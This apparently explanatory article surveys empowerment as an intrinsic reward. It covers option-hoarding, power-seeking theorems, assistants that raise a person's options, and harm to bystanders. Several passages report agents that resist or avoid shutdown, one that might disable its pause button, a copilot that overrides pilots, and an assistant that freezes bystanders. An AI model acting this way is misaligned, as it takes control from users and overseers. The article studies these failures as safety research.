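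Without any task reward, a running robot learned to go forwards and backwards at different speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. In several standard tests, one of the learned skills happened to solve the task. Falling over scores as well as running by this measure because the network can recognize it just as easily.

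### Potential and effective empowerment

The original definition of empowerment measures the most control available from a state, while skill discovery measures the control that a given set of skills achieves from that state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the first potential empowerment and the second effective empowerment. Capdepuy drew the same distinction in 2011.

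Suppose an agent stands in a hall with four doors and has learned four skills, two of which lead through the same door. If it picks skills at random, its effective empowerment is 1.5 bits. Its potential empowerment is 2 bits, because it could learn to use all four doors. In general, the effective empowerment of a set of learned skills is a lower bound on the potential empowerment of the state where they start.

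Potential and effective empowerment lead to different behaviour when they serve as rewards. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a robot is on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy rewarded for potential empowerment at every step climbs to the top, where the most routes are available, and stays there. Skills trained for effective empowerment each descend in a different direction. Methods such as DIAYN train the second kind of behaviour, usually from a fixed starting point, so they don't teach an agent to look for places with many options.

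### Where the estimates go wrong

Empowerment measured over a short horizon can miss control that takes several steps to appear. Belikov describes an agent that presses one of two buttons, then chooses a button to press again. A display shows 0 after the first press. After the second, it shows 1 if the two presses were different and 0 if they were the same. If the agent presses at random and doesn't remember its first press, neither press alone gives it any information about what the display will show. Its one-step empowerment is zero both times, but its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

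Lengthening the horizon can also change which state scores highest. In one grid that Ji and colleagues tested, a door connects the two halves of a room. Empowerment was highest in the middle of each half when the agent looked only a couple of steps ahead, and at the door when it looked about 20 steps ahead. The definition doesn't specify which horizon is right, so the designer has to choose one.

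Another limitation of learned estimates is that they count only what the agent already knows how to do. Gregor and colleagues argue that an agent should seek the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, but their bonus measures only the control it has now. An unfamiliar room full of tools may therefore score lower than a familiar empty one.

Empowerment can be infinite when states are continuous. For example, if an agent can set a dial to any position and its sensor reads the dial perfectly, the dial can carry unlimited information. Jung and colleagues avoid this by adding a little random noise to their simulations, which amounts to assuming that the agent's sensors or actions have limited precision. The designer chooses the amount of noise, and less noise raises every estimate. Larger movements also raise the estimates, so Belikov recommends limiting the range of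 actions as well.

Even a finite estimate can reward useless precision. An agent that can reliably put its finger in 1,000 distinguishable positions within a millimetre has 10 bits of empowerment, but those positions are equivalent for almost any practical purpose. More generally, Ji and colleagues prove that in continuous worlds, empowerment can grow without limit while the agent's ability to earn a smoothly varying reward shrinks towards zero. They also prove that in worlds with a finite number of states, if rewards are equally likely to appear anywhere, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for what the agent can earn on average by picking its best skill.

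A state with higher empowerment is not necessarily more useful for a given task. Suppose that from one state the agent can reliably reach either of two rooms. From another state it can choose either of those rooms or a third, but it reaches the room it chose only 70% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two at random. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.4 bits. If the task's reward is in the third room, only the second state is useful.

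Finally, an agent may gain empowerment from variables that are easy to control but don't matter. Belikov expects an agent to get stuck on a switch with many settings, and notes that DIAYN's skills can be told apart by how a robot waves its arms. In another of his examples, an agent that can move around a disc learns skills that each occupy a different slice of it. The agent can then reveal its skill by taking a small step from the centre, so it never needs to visit the rest of the disc.

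Designers can limit what an agent is rewarded for controlling by choosing which variables count toward empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a state's empowerment from the skills an agent can carry out there. In a survival game similar to *Minecraft*, the paper counted only the agent's inventory. If it had included health and hunger, the agent could have earned a bonus for learning to lower its own health on purpose. For a simulated robot with a ball, the paper tried counting all 42 variables, including the robot's joint angles, and then only the ball's position.

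## What empowerment-maximising agents do, and why they hoard options

An agent that earns an empowerment bonus at every step looks for places where it could do many things. It earns the bonus just for being able to do them, so it has no reason to do any of them. Until recently, most experiments with the bonus were too small to show how these agents behave in complex environments. *Scaling Empowered Agents* tested the bonus in a survival game and on simulated robots.

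### One policy gathers options and another uses them

Ji and colleagues train two policies together. A gathering policy moves the agent to states with many options, and a skill policy carries out skills from wherever the gathering policy stops. Training repeats these steps:

1. The gathering policy acts for 100 steps.
2. The program picks a random skill, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the episode, another 300 steps for the robots and up to 900 in the game.
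3. As in earlier skill-learning methods, the skill policy earns more when a classifier can recognize its skill, here from the state where the skill began and a later state.
4. The program estimates the empowerment of a state from the average score that eight random skills would earn if they started there.
5. The gathering policy receives this estimate as its reward at every step.

The survival game *Crafter* has 17 actions and 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, building a furnace and defeating an enemy. The agent received no reward for the achievements, only for control over its inventory. After a billion steps it completed 7 to 8 achievements per episode. The best earlier method without task rewards reached about 5.5 in the same number of steps.

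Two details weaken this comparison. First, to train the classifier, the program also ran copies of the game from saved states, which added 0.9 simulated steps for every step in the official count. Second, some of the agent's success came from a bonus that did not yet measure empowerment. A true estimate of empowerment includes a term that discourages exploration, and Ji and colleagues left it out for the first 30% of training, then phased it in. The agent learned far fewer achievements when they included the term from the start. It completed more than nine when they never included it, but then its bonus did not measure empowerment.

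The agent's behaviour was nevertheless much richer than in earlier work. In one episode, the gathering policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a tree, collect stone, build a furnace or fight. Early in training, the agent learned to build a house from plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. The pictures of building come from selected episodes, but all five training runs produced examples.

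The agent also killed or dodged zombies and skeletons. Its bonus did not count health, but death would have left it with no empowerment. An agent given a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive learned to survive but not to craft anything complicated.

The robots showed the same pattern of gathering and then using options:

- **A four-legged robot in an arena.** When the bonus counted all 42 variables, the gathering policy walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. The skills then led away in many directions.
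- **The same robot with only the ball's position counted.** The gathering policy walked to the ball, and the skills kicked and dribbled it in different directions.
- **A gripper with three blocks in a corner.** The bonus counted only the blocks' positions. The gathering policy moved the gripper behind the blocks, where it could easily reach them, and kept it there. The skills then knocked the blocks in different directions.

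Ji and colleagues also tested the older methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Zhao and colleagues, rebuilding parts of them because the full code was not public. With all 42 variables counted, the four-legged robot hardly moved under either method.

Ji and colleagues describe the gathering policy as accruing power and the skills as spending it. Their program switches from the gathering policy to the skills after 100 steps. The gathering policy's own reward would not make it stop waiting beside the blocks.

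### Why the agent keeps its coin

Option-hoarding means keeping options open past the point where using one would serve the task or the user. It follows directly from the formula. Suppose an agent has a coin that it can keep or spend on one of seven goods, and that after a purchase it has no choices left. With the coin, it can bring about eight outcomes in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After a purchase, it has 0 bits. If the good gives an extrinsic reward of R, the agent compares:

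keep for ever: 3β + 0.99 × 3β + 0.99² × 3β + … = 3β / (1 − 0.99) = 300β

spend now: R

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent therefore keeps the coin unless the good yields a reward of more than about 300β. The table shows how much reward a good must yield before the agent buys it, for other discount factors γ and bonus weights β.

| Discount factor | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
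| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.999 | 3 | 30 | 300 |

An agent that discounts the future less hoards more. With β = 0.01, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 buys a good worth 1, but an agent with γ = 0.99 never does.

A person may save money in case a better use turns up, and spend it when one does, but the agent with the coin already knows all seven goods. Keeping the coin for k steps and then spending it gives 300β(1 − 0.99ᵏ) + 0.99ᵏR, which is a weighted average of 300β and R. No delay can beat the better of the two, so the agent either buys at once or never buys.

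The threshold also rises with the number of goods, even if nobody wants the extra ones. With 15 goods instead of seven, the coin gives 4 bits and the threshold is 400β. If a new coin arrives ten steps after a purchase and the agent can carry only one at a time, the agent loses only ten steps of bonus by spending, and the threshold with seven goods falls to about 29β.

A fixed deadline also changes the result. If the episode ends after 100 steps whatever the agent does, and the reward for buying a good is between 3β and 300β, the agent keeps the coin for 99 steps and buys on the last one, so it serves the user as late as possible.

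Hoarding also depends on how many steps ahead the empowerment calculation looks. If the shop is several steps away and the calculation covers only one step, the coin earns a bonus only at the counter, so the agent stands there holding it. Looking further ahead can make hoarding worse. Suppose one of the seven goods is a toolbox that the agent can switch freely between 16 arrangements, which is worth 4 bits. An agent that looks one step ahead buys the toolbox, because 4 bits is more than the coin's 3. For an agent that looks two steps ahead, the coin can lead to the 16 arrangements, the six other goods or the unspent coin. Those 23 outcomes are worth about 4.5 bits, so the agent keeps the coin.

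An empowerment agent may give up one option to gain more. In *Crafter*, the agent used its wood to build a crafting table, which let it make tools. It had no reason to give up options for a result that the user wanted if that result opened no new ones.

A toy that is easy to control can keep an agent from its task, even though playing with it uses nothing up. Suppose a panel has 32 buttons, each of which lights a different lamp. Standing next to it gives the agent 5 bits of empowerment per step, which adds up to a discounted bonus of 500β with γ = 0.99. If the agent's task is in the next room, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, an agent with β = 0.01 stays at the panel, where its total bonus is 5. It gets the bonus for being able to press the buttons, whether or not it presses any. For the same reason, an assistant could stay near a person's controls without helping.

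Similarly, with one version of the classifier and all 42 variables counted, the four-legged robot's policies learned tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart, so the estimated empowerment was high even though the robot hardly went anywhere. A more flexible classifier also produced higher estimates for this robot and worse behaviour. When only the ball counted, the skills trained with this classifier barely moved it, and it reached 280 of the 576 squares in the arena, compared with 539 for the standard method. Ji and colleagues reduce the problem by adding random noise to the states that the classifier sees, so that very small movements stop counting.

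### Combining the bonus with a task

The coin shows how empowerment and a task can conflict, but the two can also help each other. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, published in 2019, give the agent a reward with a weight on each part:

reward = αR + β log [p(a|s,s′) / π(a|s)]

Here R is the task reward, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chose action a in state s, and p(a|s,s′) is the probability that it chose a once the next state s′ is also known. The second part is large on average when the agent varies its actions and the action it took can be inferred from the next state. The agent sums this part over all future steps, so it also values states that lead to more control later.

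Leibfried and colleagues prove that this combined problem has a single set of best state values and that an algorithm can find them. They then varied the weights on empowerment and the task reward in a grid with a goal in the lower left. With empowerment alone, the highest values were in the upper right, where the agent could reach many cells, and the lowest were near corners and dead ends. With the task reward alone, the highest values were near the goal. With equal weights, the values ranged from roughly 19 to 23, compared with 10 to 35 for the task reward alone. The agent had less reason to go anywhere in particular because the two rewards favoured opposite parts of the grid.

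On simulated robots, empowerment helped most at the beginning of training, when a poor policy rarely earns any task reward. It sped up early learning on three pendulum tasks. One version also improved early learning for a four-legged robot, and the other did so for a hopping robot and a humanoid. By the end of training, neither version was consistently better than soft actor-critic, a strong standard algorithm. Leibfried and colleagues explain that a task may give high rewards in states where the agent has little control, so that empowerment and task reward partly conflict.

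They suggest changing the balance between the two during training. In the coin example, reducing β from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the threshold from 3 to 0.3, so the agent goes from never buying a good worth 1 to buying it at once. But an agent that spent its training beside the shop may never have learned what the goods are worth.

### Agents that never settle

Another kind of bonus removes the incentive to sit still. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to follow as many different paths of actions and states as possible. Its reward at each step is:

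w₁H(A|s) + w₂H(S′|s,a)

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. Unlike empowerment, which depends on what the agent could do, this reward depends on what it does. An agent that always keeps its coin has an action entropy of zero and receives no reward.

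With γ = 0.99, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the best policy keeps the coin with a probability of about 95% at each step and otherwise buys one of the seven goods at random, so the coin lasts about 20 steps on average. The agent spends it even though the purchase ends all variety, because choosing freely means sometimes choosing to buy. This doesn't serve the user much better, however, since the agent picks the good at random.

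Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared several agents in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Every step used energy, and an agent that ran out could not move. The occupancy agent stored energy and then travelled through all four rooms, going straight to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source. An empowerment agent that looked five steps ahead went back and forth between a food source and the middle of a room, where it could reach the most cells.

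In another test, a pole stood on a moving cart, and the episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge. The empowerment agent kept the pole close to upright, where it had the most control. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side so much that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe it as dancing. In a third test, a mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food the cat was guarding. The occupancy agent went around in both directions about equally often, while an agent rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time.

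Occupancy agents avoid death for the same reason they keep moving, since a dead agent has no more choices to make. Their reward doesn't run out with experience, so they have no stopping point, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues intend. In the theory, food matters only because it lets the agent keep moving.

The second entropy can bring back the noisy-TV problem. In a version of the four rooms where one room moved the agent at random, agents with a larger w₂ spent more time in that room. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time in it, because they could not reliably find food there.

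Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, made the task harder by hiding whether food was available. Two food sources stood in opposite corners of a five-by-five grid, and the agent could tell whether one had food only by going there. The occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps. An active-inference agent, which tries to reach preferred states and reduce its uncertainty about the world, made 3.8 trips when its randomness was set so that it survived about as long as the occupancy agent. The empowerment agent found one source and stayed near it.

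Part of this difference comes from the horizon. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, but the corners are eight steps apart, so its calculation did not include the other source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not test a ten-step horizon because it would have taken much more computation. Moreno-Bote also helped propose the occupancy principle, so these comparisons come from its supporters.

### Power as a means and power as an aim

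People who worry about advanced AI have long argued that capable agents with almost any goal may seek power, even if nobody builds in a drive for it, because power is useful for many goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. An empowerment bonus instead makes having options a goal in itself.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the instrumental argument into mathematical form. They define the power of a state as the average return that an agent could get from it, over a range of possible goals:

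POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Each goal is a reward function R, and V*(s) is the return from state s under the best policy for that goal. The formula subtracts the reward for being in s, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose that the rewards for keeping the coin and for having each of the seven goods are random numbers between 0 and 1. Before a purchase, the agent can choose the best of the eight, so its power is 8/9, or about 0.89. After a purchase, it can get only the reward for the good it bought, which averages 0.5. The coin therefore gives the agent more power as well as more empowerment. But an agent that maximises one particular set of rewards spends the coin immediately unless keeping it is the best option, which is true for only one set in eight. An agent with the empowerment bonus keeps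 the coin whatever the rewards are, if β is large enough.

The two measures also grow differently with the number of outcomes. With 1,000 possible outcomes instead of eight, power rises only from 0.89 to 0.999, because the best of eight random rewards is already close to the maximum. Empowerment rises from 3 bits to almost 10. In this example, an agent that uses options only as a means to reward soon gains little from more of them, while one with an empowerment bonus continues to gain.

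Turner and colleagues prove that if the possible futures from one state include a relabelled copy of those from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, of all the ways to reassign a set of rewards to the states, at least as many give the first state more power as give the second more power. Under further conditions, moving towards the first state is also optimal for most reward functions. A shutdown that leads to a single permanent state leaves very few possible futures, so in many environments avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

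Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows the limits of this result by proving that an action that leads to more power isn't necessarily more likely to be optimal, because getting the power can be a detour. An empowerment bonus changes this by rewarding the agent for taking the detour.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an empowerment drive can directly cause agents to seek power. In their example, an agent chooses between two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. An agent that seeks empowerment chooses the region with more control, while one that cares only about task reward may be indifferent.

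Hayashi and Takahashi also make a stronger claim about AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans optimally across all environments a computer could simulate. They study a version that learns to predict its own actions, and show that a term in its objective matches part of the formula for estimated empowerment. The term falls to zero as the agent learns, which they interpret as maximizing empowerment. But the term measures how far the agent's predictions of its own actions are from the best policy. Reducing it to zero makes the estimate of control accurate, as fully training a decoder does, but doesn't move the agent to states where it has more control. Their general point about bonuses doesn't depend on this claim, since the coin example already shows it.

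Researchers still dispute how much the theorems imply about real agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad gives the example that money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank for it, because other things matter too. The theorems support at most a tendency to keep options open, and the strongest claim needs further argument. Thorstad also reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

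In another objection, designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could make agents safe by telling them about it. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

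An agent with an empowerment bonus would go to Dreamland. If it could move to any of 1,024 distinguishable states in one step, it would earn 10 bits per step, even if nobody cared which state it was in. Counting states may be a poor way to guess an agent's goals in general, but an empowerment bonus directly rewards an agent for being able to reach more states.

Thorstad's final objection concerns the word "most". An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Thorstad could help an old woman across the street or rob her, and swapping the values Thorstad places on those outcomes would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad nearly became one. Similarly, the number of reward functions that favour power doesn't show how likely training is to produce one of them. The objection is weaker against an empowerment bonus, because the designers chose that reward, although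 training may still produce an agent that pursues something else.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and to Gallow with a partial defence. Tarsney replaces the reinforcement-learning setting with decision trees, in which an agent can have any preferences over the final outcomes, and represents ignorance about its goals by choosing them at random. Power is a convergent goal in this setting, but the result often doesn't predict what an agent will do, because one often can't say which of two options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. Similarly, whether a plot of land or an influential friend gives a person more power can depend on that person's goals.

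Tarsney finds that the prediction becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal. An empowerment bonus also influences behaviour in less extreme cases, because it gives every state a number and so ranks the land against the friend whatever the agent might use them for.

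## Empowerment when other people or agents are involved

Agents that share a world can increase or reduce each other's options. An agent that seeks its own empowerment may therefore reduce another agent's options, even if its reward has no term for that agent. Designers can also reward an agent for someone else's empowerment, such as that of the person it assists.

### Agents that each seek their own empowerment

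Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extended empowerment to groups by treating the other agents' actions as noise. In the formula for a single control, their effect adds to the sensor noise:

½ log₂ [1 + S / (N + I)]

S is the variance of the agent's own signal, N is the variance of the sensor noise, and I is the variance caused by other agents. With S = 15 and N = 1, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment when it is alone, but only 1 bit when other agents add I = 4.

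Each agent's empowerment depends on how the others might act, so the program has to compute all the values together. It takes the agents in turn and gives each one the probability distribution over actions that maximises its own empowerment while the others' distributions stay fixed. It repeats this until the distributions stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own distribution. Each agent then takes the action that most increases its own empowerment.

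In the first experiment, an elastic tendon connected the tips of two pendulums. Each agent could turn only its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. An agent has the most control when its pendulum is upright, because a small push can then send it either way. When one agent was much stronger, it swung its pendulum upright and kept it there, and the tendon prevented the weaker agent from doing the same. When the agents were similarly strong, both pendulums could stay upright, although each agent usually had less empowerment than a dominant one. Neither agent was rewarded for dominating or cooperating, so the result depended on their strengths and the tendon.

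The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Without empowerment, they soon all moved in the same direction, and each lost most of its control over its own heading. When each agent steered to maximise that control, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

Shah and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 model in which agents tried to keep as many different future views as possible within reach. Those agents flocked in one direction, so the behaviour of a group depends on what its members sense.

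Agents can also maximise another agent's empowerment. When the right pendulum maximised the left one's empowerment, the left one stood upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not get up alone. In a flock of 100, all the other agents maximised one leader's empowerment. They lined up with each other while the leader moved the opposite way, giving up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's. These agents planned with a known model of simple physics, so the experiments show what the objective favours but not what agents would learn in a more complicated world.

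### Assistants that increase a person's options

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", applied the idea to helping people. An assistant usually has to guess what a person wants, and a wrong guess can make its help harmful. Their assistant instead receives:

reward = R + c × the person's estimated empowerment

R covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, and c is the bonus weight. In one example, a robot operates four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that wrongly guesses that the person wants B opens only that door, while one that considers the person's options opens both B and C. The second robot leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

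Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid where heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. The table shows how many times the person reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
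| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

The assistant that inferred goals failed when it put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal, so neither made progress. The empowerment assistant avoided this, but it helped more slowly. Inferring the goal worked better when the list of candidates was short and included the right one.

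Du and colleagues then tested real people on *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could replace the player's input when it estimated that another action was much better. It received the player's last 20 inputs but not the location of the landing site. Exact empowerment would have taken too long to compute, so the program simulated ten random flights from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions as a substitute.

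Twenty people practised for 25 games, then played 50 with a copilot trained with the bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.55). Their comments suggest that this copilot slowed and steadied the lander but gave them less control over the side thrusters.

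### Hoarding someone else's options

These results used a small bonus weight, c = 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover in the air. The lander can reach many positions from the air but not from the ground, so landing uses up the pilot's options just as a purchase uses up the agent's coin. Here, however, the copilot hoards options on the pilot's behalf and prevents the pilot from using them.

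The copilot lands only if the reward for landing exceeds the total bonus it could still earn by hovering. The designers could lower the bonus's weight because they knew that players want to land. If an assistant's only reward is the person's empowerment, lowering the weight doesn't help, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

The program's empowerment estimate made this worse. It measured where the lander could go under random controls, not where the pilot could steer it while the copilot interfered. A copilot could therefore block every landing without losing any of its bonus. The problem did not appear in the grid, because a person who reached the goal there could still walk away from it.

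### The case that empowering people is almost enough

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that an AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values to be safe, because it only needs to empower people. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Cannell holds that at least one of these claims must be true:

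1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals do not converge on seeking empowerment.
2. An approximate empowerment drive is not useful for AGI.
3. AGI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. The difference between an altruistic and a selfish AGI comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell finds the first three implausible and accepts the fourth. Both a selfish and an altruistic AGI would predict possible futures, but the selfish one would choose those in which it has the most empowerment, and the altruistic one those in which people have the most. Cannell expects the two to behave alike at first, because an altruistic AGI needs power to help anyone, so people might not be able to tell them apart from their behavior.

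The fourth claim doesn't establish that people would like what an altruistic AGI does. To show that, Cannell relies on a stronger form of the first step, that over a long enough horizon the best plan for nearly all values is to gain power. The theorems on power-seeking support only a weaker conclusion, since gaining power can also be a detour.

People also often want to give options up. Someone who spends their savings on a trip or has a child closes off other possibilities, and a protester may ask friends to tie them to a tree. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that people value power because they can exchange it for things like friendship, beauty and fun. An AGI designed to maximize people's power would have reason to discourage that exchange, and to change people so that they no longer want to make it. For example, if automated contracts coordinated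 people better than trust does, the AGI might remove the feelings that go with trust and friendship.

Cannell argues that the copilot hovers because the game is too short. If the lander had limited fuel and its crew could continue their mission for years after landing, hovering would lead to a crash and landing would preserve far more options. Cannell also cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant acted to increase the number of states another agent could reach. With a short horizon, the assistant blocked the other agent from a tunnel that offered few options but led to a large reward, whereas it moved out of the way when the horizon was longer.

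A longer horizon helps only when using an option leads to more options later. It doesn't help with the coin, because an agent that discounts the future less hoards more. Cannell accepts that some choices, such as buying an expensive meal to eat alone, trade future options for present enjoyment. For these, Cannell would have the AGI learn people's short-term values directly, which is why the title includes "almost".

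In reply to Byrnes, Cannell suggests that an AGI could maximise people's empowerment at a set date, such as 2048, and so would not care how they used it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid the specific problem he raised. Until 2048, however, the AGI would still have a reason to stop people from using up their options. Cannell's fuller proposal uses a continuous schedule, with a discount rate and short-term values learned from people, and a definition of humanity that prevents the AGI from changing people too much. These additions require some of the knowledge of human values that empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

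### What happens to bystanders

An assistant that increases one person's options can also reduce those of others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked towards their own goals, which were replaced when reached, and boxes could block their way. The assistant learned either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal, and its reward left out the bystander.

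Yang and colleagues measured how much an agent's next move revealed about its position three steps later. They counted a bystander as disempowered if its total over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Increases user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
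|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

By the paper's definition, any decrease counts, however small, so an assistant whose effects on the bystander were good as often as bad would score about 50%. This makes the middling figures hard to interpret. The clearest result is in the last row. Whenever the bystander tried to move near the user, the goal-inferring assistant froze it, probably because its movements got in the user's way. The empowerment assistant's calculation already treated the bystander's moves as random, and Yang and colleagues suggest this gave the assistant less reason to interfere.

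The assistants also harmed bystanders in less direct ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the bystander there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also significantly reduced the user's task reward. The sum gives both people equal weight, and someone has to decide whether that is right. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

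### Counting the goals a person can reach

The usual definition of empowerment also counts control that nobody could use. Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give almost anyone billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Under that definition, they already have this option, although they have no way to find the sequence.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure of how many goals a person can actually reach. With their preferred setting, a person's power in bits is:

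W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

V(g) is the probability that the person reaches goal g if they want it. The calculation accounts for the person's mistakes, other people's likely behaviour and what the robot will actually do. The sum runs over all the goals the person might have, so the robot doesn't need to guess which one they have now.

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can reach reliably. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2, or 1 bit of power. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, can reach any of four outcomes with probability ½, so the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. Standard empowerment gives 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome shows which toss the person chose.

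Accounting for a person's mistakes also limits how many options a robot should offer. Suppose a person picks the button they want 95% of the time when there are two, and makes more mistakes as the number grows. In Heitzig and Potham's model, five buttons give this person 1.8 bits of power, 19 give 2.4 and 100 give only 1.5, so the robot would offer about 19. Standard empowerment would be 6.6 bits for 100 buttons and would keep rising as more were added.

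Under this measure, the robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an irreversible command, which reduces mistakes and keeps the choice open a little longer. In a simple model where the person makes an error 10% of the time, it asks twice and then obeys. A robot that never obeyed would gain nothing by keeping the choice open, because the person has zero probability of reaching a goal that the robot always blocks. The measure therefore avoids the flaw in the copilot's estimate, which counted positions that the copilot would not let the pilot reach.

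Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power by adding up 1/X for everyone, where X is each person's sum of squared probabilities, and have the robot keep the total low. Suppose a user and a bystander each have two certain options, so the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one of the bystander's options, the bystander's 1/X alone rises to 1, so the total is above 1 even if the user gains a million options. A robot maximising a simple sum of bits would make the exchange, since the user gains about 19 bits and the bystander loses one.

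Heitzig and Potham derived most of these behaviours by analysing small models. They also trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door blocked a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing the goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also combines power fairly across people and time. It starts from the hypothesis that an AI can be both safe and useful without knowing anyone's goals.

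The 2025 analysis gives some reasons for doubt. The robot might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them cooperate. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it expected to be very helpful, it might also disable its pause button.

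## Curiosity and empowerment in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When researchers train one by reinforcement learning, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Count Counts* that the result of an action is then certain, at least in tasks such as mathematics where the model works without outside tools. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The model therefore has to learn only which texts earn the reward, not how its environment responds.

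The reward usually comes once, at the end, for a correct final answer. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

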